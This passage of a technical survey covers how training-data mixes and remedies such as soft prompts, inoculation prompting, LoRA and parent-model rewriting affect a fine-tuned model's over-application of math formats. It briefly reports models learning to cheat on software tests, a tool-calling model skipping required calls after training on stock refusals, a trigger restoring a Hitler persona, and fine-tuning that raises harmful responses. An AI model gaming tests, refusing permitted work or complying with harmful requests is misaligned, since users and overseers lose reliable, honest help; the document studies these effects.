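| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 OpenOrca | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Training on four times as much math and code did not improve the model's ability to follow general instructions. Replacing an eighth of the larger dataset with OpenOrca examples raised the model's IFEval score by 16 points without lowering its average on the other tests, which included math and coding. The source of the general data also mattered, since the same number of Alpaca examples raised the IFEval score much less.

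These scores don't show how often the model calculated when it shouldn't have. They also don't separate variety from share, because each row with general data has both more variety and less UltraInteract than the row without it. A test on coding models comes closer to separating the two. When 2,000 of CodeQwen-7B's 20,000 training examples were general instructions from Alpaca, its average on four coding tests was 68.1. Replacing half of those 2,000 with reasoning questions from another collection raised it to 68.5. With 4,000 non-coding examples, the same change raised the average from 66.0 to 67.7.

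Zhang and colleagues take this as support for variety across subjects, but their results for another model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, are less consistent. Splitting that model's non-coding examples between two sources lowered the score in three of four comparisons. Alpaca is already varied, so a second source may not have added much. The evidence for including some general data is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of kinds.

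### Examples near the boundary

Some non-math examples teach much more than others. Consider a model whose log-odds of calculating depend on two features of a prompt:

log-odds = −6 + h · (asks "how many") + g · (supplies quantities to combine)

Each expression in parentheses is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. During math-only training, every prompt has both features, so h and g rise together. When the model calculates for 99.9% of word problems, h and g are each about 6.45.

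A question about who wrote Hamlet neither asks "how many" nor supplies quantities to combine, so its log-odds stay at −6 and the model calculates in reply only 0.25% of the time. Adding that question to the training data would change neither h, the weight on "how many", nor g, the weight on supplied quantities. The question about the moons of Mars does ask "how many", which gives it log-odds of 0.45 and a 61% chance of an unwanted calculation. Training on it lowers h sharply. For the model to keep solving word problems, g then has to rise, so whether the model calculates comes to depend on whether the prompt supplies quantities to combine.

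Ren's formula supports the same conclusion, because a prompt that resembles a word problem but needs a different response is likely to have both a large error and a high similarity to word problems. The prompts below are invented examples.

| Prompt | Shared with a word problem | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| How many moons does Mars have? | "How many" | The number, from memory |
| Who wrote the 5-act play Hamlet? | A number | A name |
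| Natalia sold 48 clips in April. How many did Natalia sell in May? | "How many" and a quantity | An explanation that the problem doesn't say |
| Natalia sold 48 clips in April and 24 in May. Write a headline about this. | Quantities | A headline |

For the nutrition models, the equivalent would have been training inputs that weren't meals, paired with the response the prompt asked for.

In one version of the string experiments, between 10% and 50% of the training examples had a rule that didn't apply, and the model had to return the string unchanged. For instance, the rule iss → art doesn't change "canada", which doesn't contain "iss". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on more than about 400 rules handled new rules correctly, both when they applied and when they didn't. The share of such examples made little difference.

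With fewer rules, the models overgeneralized and returned every new string unchanged, including the ones they should have rewritten. Returning the string unchanged was the most common single behavior in the data. If 10% of 100,000 examples call for no change and the rest are split evenly among 100 rules, there are 10,000 no-change examples but only 900 rewrites for each rule. Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, failed in the same way on a harder task that also required encrypting the replacement word.

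Tool-calling models can also learn to make too many calls or too few. Kovalenko and Redchych's Qwen3-4B made more needless calls after training on one mix. After training on another, which included stock refusals, it skipped most of the calls that one test required. The mixes also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't simply add a batch of identical refusals.

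Adding matched pairs would be safer. Each word problem with missing information could have a counterpart that supplies it, and each request for a headline could be paired with a request for the total. A model can't do well on such pairs by always calculating or by always declining. The responses should also vary in wording, or the model may learn one stock sentence as a new format.

### What variety costs

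If the total amount of training data is fixed, each example added from another task replaces one from the target task. With 20,000 examples, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 64.2 on the coding tests after training on code alone, 67.1 when 10% of the data was general instructions, and 64.5 when 25% was. The 10% mix also did slightly better than 75,000 examples of code alone, which gave 66.4. A developer can avoid replacing target-task examples by adding the general ones on top of the original data, but then each pass through the data takes longer.

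Tasks can also conflict. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a model for math and search, reports that too large a share of long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions. The team compared several mixes, repeatedly adjusting the shares of long reasoning, direct answers and instruction-following examples before choosing the final one. Some prompts need a long solution and others a one-line answer, so the model has to learn when to use each, and a lopsided mix makes one of them the default.

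Adding subjects to the mix doesn't help much if every answer still has the same form. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, adding chemistry and business to the math didn't protect instruction following, perhaps because one model had written all the responses.

Collections with many tasks can also have this weakness. Wang and colleagues note that responses in their 1,616 tasks tend to be short, so a model trained on them would get little practice at writing letters or essays. The form of the prompt matters too. When test prompts contained only a written definition of the task, a model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while one trained on prompts with one worked example and no definition scored 22.1. Training on prompts with both made models much less sensitive to the form of the test prompt.

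A developer can check for uniform answers by asking whether one way of answering would work for every example in the dataset. If a model could do well on all of them while always ending with a bare number, the data doesn't teach it when a number is out of place. The same check works for response length, language and opening words.

### What developers put in their mixes

Recipes published in 2026 differ widely in how much math they include. Math makes up about 3% of the mix in *Tucano 2 Cool*, which describes Portuguese models, and in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, which describes models for coding agents. It makes up 11% in *AutoIndexer*, a study of a new way to generate text, and 25% in one of the mixes in *Puro-2B*, which describes a small model trained on a very low budget.

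| Recipe | Math | Main other components |
|---|---|---|
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 3.1%, including other step-by-step reasoning | 80.1% general instructions, 4% structured output |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | About 3% | About 75% agentic coding, 22% non-agentic examples |
| *AutoIndexer* | 11% | 37% general instructions, 37% coding |
| *Puro-2B* | 25% | 10% each of code, instruction following and safety |

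The *AutoIndexer* figures are sampling weights and the others are shares of tokens, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. None of these models is a math specialist, and someone developing one would have good reason to use a larger share. The choice doesn't always come from careful tuning. *AutoIndexer* added math instructions because its original eight sources contained none.

Larger projects often draw on many more sources. *Jais 3* (2026), about an Arabic-centered model, describes a mix with 138 entries and 22.2 million examples, a quarter of it replayed from an earlier training stage. But an entry can be just one part of a dataset, so the mix may cover far fewer than 138 kinds of task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the kinds of task in its mix, including math, coding, science, role-playing, creative writing and safety.

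Even models built for reasoning are trained on a good deal besides math. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training data for a model that reasons at length before answering. The mix includes about 753,000 math examples from one source and roughly 356,000 examples of following precise instructions. Mixes like this show what experienced developers consider worth including, but finding out which parts a model could do without would require training it again with each part removed.

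### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B was meant to be a math and coding specialist, but its developers still trained it on other tasks. Its predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, reportedly responded to a greeting as though it were a problem to solve. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that the supervised fine-tuning data covered general chat and instruction following as well as math, code and science, but they don't give the share of each.

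The general data seems to have been used only in the first stage of fine-tuning, which made five passes through the data. For the second stage, the developers discarded every example with fewer than 5,000 tokens of reasoning, then removed the problems that VibeThinker-1.5B found relatively easy. Very little ordinary conversation could have passed those filters. The model then went through reinforcement learning on math, code and science, followed by another round of fine-tuning on its best solutions in those three fields. Only the last stage returned to general requests, with reinforcement learning on instructions about format, order, keywords and similar conditions.

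The finished model scored 93.4 on IFEval, higher than many much larger models. Xu and colleagues say this shows that training for reasoning did not compromise instruction following. That is a fair description of the final model, but we can't attribute the score to the chat examples in the first stage, because the last stage trained the model on requests very similar to IFEval's and rewarded it using programs that checked the same sorts of conditions. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers did not publish controlled tests of every stage.

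The reported benchmarks also leave out ordinary questions. They cover competition math, programming, graduate-level science and instructions whose completion can be checked, so they don't show how the model would respond to a greeting or a question about Hamlet. The model scored 70.2 on the science questions, well below the best large models. Its developers attribute the gap to the limited knowledge a small model can hold.

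The developers were also concerned about conflict between fields. During fine-tuning they saved copies of the model, for each field chose the copy that found the most valid solutions, and merged the chosen copies' parameters. They say this reduces interference between the fields, but they don't report results without it.

The math data may have affected how VibeThinker-3B identifies itself. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked in Chinese why it still identified itself as DeepSeek, another company's model, and why it couldn't adjust how long it thought. WeiboAI replied that some of the math reasoning data came from open collections of mixed origin, which could lead the model to give different identities. The developers had not specifically trained it to state its identity or to choose between quick and lengthy thinking.

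If that explanation is right, solutions to math problems affected the answer to an unrelated question, "Who are you?", and general chat data evidently didn't prevent it. The *Olmo 3* mix includes 290 prompts about the model's identity among its millions of examples. Before training the 32-billion-parameter version, its developers also filtered out responses that named other models.

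## What helps when the task mix cannot be changed?

A developer may have no general examples to add to the training data, or may be using a math model that someone else trained. Several remedies work without changing the task mix. During training, a developer can confine the learned format to a part that can be removed later, or limit how much the model changes. After training, a developer can use the parent model to correct or replace the fine-tuned model's answers.

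### A removable home for the format

Wang and colleagues designed a method called ProMoT to prevent the failure they saw in mT5, which answered almost everything with "True" or "False" after training on that format. ProMoT stores the format in a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors that the software inserts before the user's text. The model processes them like the vectors for ordinary words, but they don't have to match any real words. Training has two stages:

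1. The developer freezes the model and trains only the soft prompt. All the examples share a format, so the soft prompt picks it up early, and it is too small to learn much else.
2. The developer freezes the soft prompt, leaves it attached and trains the model on the same task. The soft prompt already makes the format predictable, so the format adds little to the loss and the model mostly learns content.

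Afterwards, the developer attaches the soft prompt to queries of the trained kind and leaves it off all others.

The results for multiple-choice science questions are especially clear, because ordinary fine-tuning on the answers A, B, C and D ruined the model's performance on every other task.

| Test, with one solved example in the prompt | Parent model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
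| CB (answers: True, False or Neither) | 46.4 | 0 | 41.1 |
| WiC (answers: True or False) | 49.7 | 0 | 50.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | under 0.1 | 21.1 |
| English to German translation | 4.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 6.4 | 0 | 7.5 |

ProMoT also did better on the science questions themselves, with 81.6% correct compared with 77.2%.

ProMoT gave weaker protection when the model was trained on English to French translation. The TriviaQA score fell from 17.6 to 13.6 and the summary score from 6.4 to 1.5, although ordinary fine-tuning reduced both almost to zero. The score for translation into German rose from 4.0 to 15.5, so some of the translation skill carried over without the tendency to write in French. With PaLM 8B, the average score over eight tests fell from 26.1 to 22.4 with ProMoT and to 17.8 with ordinary fine-tuning.

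The separate first stage is essential. Training the soft prompt and the model together on True/False answers gave a TriviaQA score of only 0.8. Using low-rank adapters instead of the soft prompt for the French training left the TriviaQA score at about 5.

In the main experiments, the first stage took 5,000 steps and the second 1,000, while ordinary fine-tuning took 1,000. A soft prompt has few parameters, but each training step still requires running the whole model. Some developers could stop after the first stage. That stage leaves the model unchanged, so removing the soft prompt restores the parent exactly. For mT5, stopping there lowered accuracy on the True/False task by less than a point. For PaLM 8B, the French translation score was 13.6, compared with 33.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

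In a math model, written steps are part of the format but also help the model get the right answer, so the developer would probably need to attach the soft prompt to math queries. The software would then have to recognize those queries.

### A test on newer models

Okuda and Tsuruoka (奥田 and 鶴岡, 2026) applied ProMoT to newer chat models, though they measured safety instead of over-application. In *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響*, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,425 harmless how-to answers. They wrote the same content as prose, as bulleted lists and as JSON, a strict data format. Then they sent the model 1,320 harmful requests.

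Before training, 6% of the model's responses were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 45% with prose, 61% with lists and 72% with JSON. The content was the same each time, so the differences between the three must come from the format. With ProMoT, the figure for prose was 8.8%.

At the same learning rate, however, the model learned only about half as much with ProMoT, judging by how closely its answers matched the meaning of the reference answers. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate in the second stage.

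| Training on prose | Learning rate | Harmful responses | Similarity to reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0% | 0.863 |
| Ordinary | 0.00005 | 45.1% | 0.886 |
| ProMoT | 0.00005 | 8.8% | 0.875 |
| ProMoT | 0.0002 | 13.2% | 0.894 |
| ProMoT | 0.0003 | 23.5% | 0.893 |
| ProMoT | 0.0005 | 56.5% | 0.893 |

At a learning rate of 0.0002, the model learned more than with ordinary fine-tuning and gave less than a third as many harmful responses. Higher rates did not increase similarity further, and at 0.0005 the protection disappeared. The first stage used only half a pass through the data, so ProMoT may not always need a long first stage.

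### Naming the format in the training prompt

A developer can also try to tie the format to an ordinary written request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with GSM8K in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the solutions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then also used Spanish and capitals when answering general chat prompts.

In another run, the researchers began every training prompt with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out when they tested the model. The model then answered general prompts in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish with normal capitalization. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program developed the same technique in parallel, for problems such as models that learn to cheat on software tests.

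Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the instruction already leads the model to write Spanish, the Spanish words add little to the loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to write Spanish by default.

The toy model of math-only training shows the same effect. Suppose each training prompt asks for a calculation, and this request has its own number, r, which starts at 4. The log-odds of treating a word problem as math are then u + a_m + r, so the model treats 98% of word problems as math before any training. The three numbers receive the same gradient, so u contributes a third of any rise in the log-odds. To reach 99%, the log-odds must rise by 0.60, so u rises by 0.20, compared with 2.30 without the request.

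| Word problems treated as math in training | Factual questions treated as math, trained without the request | Factual questions treated as math, trained with it | Word problems treated as math if the request is now missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 12% | 87% |
| 99.99% | 83% | 22% | 97% |

The last column, for the model trained with the request, shows a side effect. Part of what the model learned about word problems depends on the request. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) describe this in real models, where a fixed training prompt can keep even wanted traits from appearing when the prompt is absent. They found that rephrasing the prompt during training reduces the problem.

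Varying the wording of training prompts can also make the trained skill more reliable. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reasoning and reading tasks, then tested it with prompts it had not seen. Average accuracy was 81.9% after training with one human-written prompt and 87.6% after training with a changing selection of prompts, which also made accuracy vary much less between test prompts. The study didn't test queries unrelated to the training tasks.

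### When naming the format isn't enough

Wang and colleagues' True/False training prompts included the question "Is it true or false?", but mT5 still carried the answer format over to other tasks. Adding a solved example to every training prompt didn't help either, and the TriviaQA score stayed near zero. This may be because mT5 had no instruction tuning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculation prompting is unreliable when a prompt can't bring out the trait before training, which is often true of base models.

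The nutrition models' training prompts also described the format in detail. But Tang and colleagues tested the models only with those prompts, so the results don't show whether the models would use the format without them.

Even when the technique works, the habit is still there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that an instruction during training kept models from identifying as Adolf Hitler by default, but that they still identified as him 90% of the time when the instruction was present. Close paraphrases also brought the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models and found that similarity in the model's own activations predicted which prompts would do this better than similarity in wording. A math model could therefore start calculating in response to a prompt that doesn't look much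 like the training request.

Developers can also leave the instruction off a few examples that don't have the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), 5% of the examples lacked that trait. Giving them a neutral prompt preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced the unwanted one on average, although it made the unwanted trait more common in one of six setups. Every GSM8K solution ends with the same marker, so a developer would first have to rewrite some solutions without it.

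Inoculation adapters don't need an instruction that the model will obey. A developer first trains a small add-on to the model using only examples of the unwanted trait, then freezes it, leaves it attached during the main training, and discards it afterwards. For a math model, the examples could be ordinary questions answered with needless calculations. Riché and colleagues tested adapters in nine setups, none of them about math formats. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, and fewer prompts could bring them back than with written instructions. It also preserved less of the wanted traits, and the results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were overall.

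### A lower learning rate and fewer steps

A more familiar approach is to lower the learning rate. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the model's scores on math, science and database questions fell by an average of 34.7% in relative terms. At 0.0000001, they fell by 1.6%.

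The score on MBPP, which tests the trained task, rose by 1.3% at the lower rate, whereas it had fallen by 2.2% at the higher rate. But the model had almost nothing to gain from the data at either rate, so this experiment is a poor guide to the usual trade-off. The chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues is more informative, because giving up a small gain on chemistry there prevented a larger loss on other tests.

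Stopping training earlier is less dependable because the worst damage often comes early, as it did in mT5. A short run can end after the damage but before the model has learned much math.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the kind of change that training can make. It freezes each of the model's chosen weight matrices, W, and learns an addition to it:

W_new = W + B · A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer numbers than W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank of the addition is 16, B and A have 131,072 adjustable numbers in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

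LoRA did not reduce forgetting in one direct comparison, despite its reputation for doing so. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MBPP in three ways.

| Method | Change on MBPP | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | −28.0% | −31.9% |
| LoRA | −21.8% | −38.2% |
| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | −15.2% | −8.5% |

The experiments on OLMo 2 1B suggest a possible reason. Removing the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix undid much of the damage. LoRA can easily represent a change in one direction, so it can still learn a shift that affects every prompt.

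LoRA does have one practical advantage. If the developer keeps the added weights separate from the parent model's, the software can turn them off for queries that aren't about math, which restores the parent model exactly. As with a soft prompt, this works only if the software can recognize those queries.

### Skipping the most surprising tokens

Training on a model's own solutions does less damage, but generating them takes time. Wu and colleagues got a similar benefit from human-written solutions by leaving some tokens out of the loss. They call this Selective Token Masking:

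L = −(1/n) · Σ_t m_t · log p(token_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

Before training, the parent model runs once on each solution and assigns every token a probability. The factor m_t is 1 if that probability is at least 40%; otherwise it is 0, which removes the token from the loss. This removed between 20% and 24% of the tokens from the loss. The removed tokens stay in the text, so the model still uses them to predict later tokens.

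In a GSM8K solution, the parent model would probably assign low probability to the opening angle brackets and the four hash marks. The fine-tuned model would then get no training in when to write them, though it would still learn how to continue after them.

The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and changes are relative to its original scores. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

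| Trained on | Method | Change on the trained task | Average change on other tasks | GPU time to prepare the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Ordinary fine-tuning | −17.8% | −14.1% | None |
| MATH | The model's own solutions | +9.6% | +0.3% | At least 2 days |
| MATH | Skipping surprising tokens | +6.4% | −0.3% | 7 minutes |
| MBPP | Ordinary fine-tuning | −2.2% | −34.7% | None |
| MBPP | The model's own solutions | +1.6% | +3.1% | 16.8 hours |
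| MBPP | Skipping surprising tokens | +3.2% | −0.2% | 4.5 minutes |

The effect depends on which tokens the developer skips. When the researchers skipped a random quarter of the MBPP tokens for Gemma 2 2B, its scores on other tasks fell by 8.6%. Skipping the most predictable quarter lowered them by 7.9%, while skipping the surprising tokens raised them by 0.4%.

Part of the explanation is that the model changes much less. In Llama, the overall size of the weight change was 0.55, compared with 17.75 for ordinary fine-tuning. Size is not the full explanation, though, because other restrictions that held the change to a similar size still lowered the other scores by 3.5% to 11.2%.

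The main risk is that surprising tokens may contain what the developer wants the model to learn. These chat models could already solve many of the problems, and their gains were small. A model learning unfamiliar facts or notation might lose more if those tokens were left out. The tests of other tasks used questions with checkable answers, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from calculating in reply to a greeting.

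### Letting the parent model write the final answer

If the math model already exists, its parent model can check its answers. In Tang and colleagues' version of this, called SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model first answers the query. The parent model then receives the query, that answer and a fixed set of instructions, and writes the final response. For math, it is instructed to return the first answer unchanged unless that answer contains a specific error or breaks an explicit requirement.

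The method corrected the polynomial answer described earlier. The parent kept the correct remainder that OpenThinker2-32B had found and rewrote the solution in lowercase, as the problem required.

| Test | Parent models | Fine-tuned models | Parent reading the fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| MathIF, correctness | 40.6% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| MathIF, constraints | 50.1% | 21.3% | 45.8% |
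| IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Recognizing input unrelated to food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

Across 19 pairs of models, the method kept an average of 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses. The second pass alone doesn't explain this. The parent nutrition models had an average error of 36.6 on English meals when they reread their own answers, compared with 18.4 when they read the fine-tuned models' answers.

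The researchers also derived a limit on how much a bad first answer can hurt. Suppose that reading it cuts the parent's probability for any domain, such as literature, by at most a fraction ρ. Then

E_final − E_parent ≤ −ln(1 − ρ)

where E is the KL divergence between the ideal distribution of answers and the model's own. If an invented calculation about Hamlet lowers these probabilities by no more than 10%, the extra error is at most about 0.11. The theorem takes ρ as given, so it doesn't tell us how easily a real parent model is misled.

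In one pair of nutrition models, the parent relied less on useless answers. Of its attention to the prompt, 37% went to the first answer when the input was a meal, but only 15% when the input was unrelated to food. However, reading harmful answers made the parents give harmful responses more often. On a set of harmful requests, the parents alone gave harmful responses 17% of the time, and versions with their safety training disabled did so 71% of the time. When the parents read those versions' answers first, they gave harmful responses 62% of the time. The parent's instructions are to check for errors and broken requirements, and a harmful answer may have neither.

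The method needs both models and two passes for every query. For the math and coding models, the second response was at most 13% as long as the first, because their first responses were thousands of tokens long. For English meals, it was about twice as long as the first. GSM8K solutions are also short, so for a model trained on them, the second response could be long relative to the first.

The second model doesn't have to be the parent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on the nutrition task, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. With the smaller model's answers as input, Gemini's error fell to 14.1.

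### Routing and averaging

Routing sends each query to only one of the two models. It works well for the Hamlet question, since the parent can answer it without the math model. The question about the moons of Mars would be harder to route because it looks more like a word problem.

Some queries need both models' abilities, as when a user wants the solution to a difficult problem written in lowercase. Tang and colleagues compared their method, SFT-as-context, with an ideal router that always picks the better of the two models' answers. On MathIF, SFT-as-context produced a correct answer that met every constraint 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the ideal router. A real router would score lower because it would sometimes pick the worse answer.

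Averaging the models' probabilities for each token worked badly on the nutrition task. The average for a token w is

p_average(w) = ½ · p_parent(w) + ½ · p_fine-tuned(w)

If the fine-tuned model is almost certain of a word, the word's average probability is close to 50% or higher, even when the parent would never choose it. This happened with the word "contributes". With averaging, the three pairs of models recognized only 44, 26 and 11 out of 100 inputs unrelated to food, while each parent alone recognized at least 97. Tang and colleagues note that averaging has worked much better on other benchmarks, so the result may depend on how certain the fine-tuned model is of its format.

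A developer can also average the models' parameters into a single model, which avoids a second pass. VibeThinker-3B's developers merged copies of their model this way, but their work doesn't show how well merging keeps a model from treating other questions as math.

### Comparing the remedies

Rewriting and routing also work with a finished model. The other remedies require control over the training.

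| Remedy | What it needs | Best evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable soft prompt (ProMoT) | A way to recognize queries of the trained kind | Wang and colleagues: TriviaQA score of 21.1 after A/B/C/D training, compared with under 0.1 | An extra training stage |
| Naming the format in training prompts | A parent model that follows the instruction | Tan and colleagues: almost no Spanish in general chat after training on Spanish solutions | Similar prompts can bring the habit back |
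| Lower learning rate | Trial runs at several rates | Wu and colleagues: decline on other tasks of 1.6%, compared with 34.7% | The model may learn less |
| LoRA | Little extra work | Wu and colleagues: no protection on MBPP unless the developer turns it off | It can still learn the unwanted shift |
| Skipping surprising tokens | One reading of the data by the parent model | Wu and colleagues: decline on other tasks of 0.3% after MATH training, compared with 14.1% | The model may miss unfamiliar material |
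| Parent writes the final answer | Both models | Tang and colleagues: 92.0% of gains kept and 94.2% of losses recovered | A second pass, and harmful answers can get through |
| Routing | Both models and a reliable router | Tang and colleagues: 27.2% on MathIF with ideal choices, compared with 21.1% for the parents alone | It can't combine the models' abilities |
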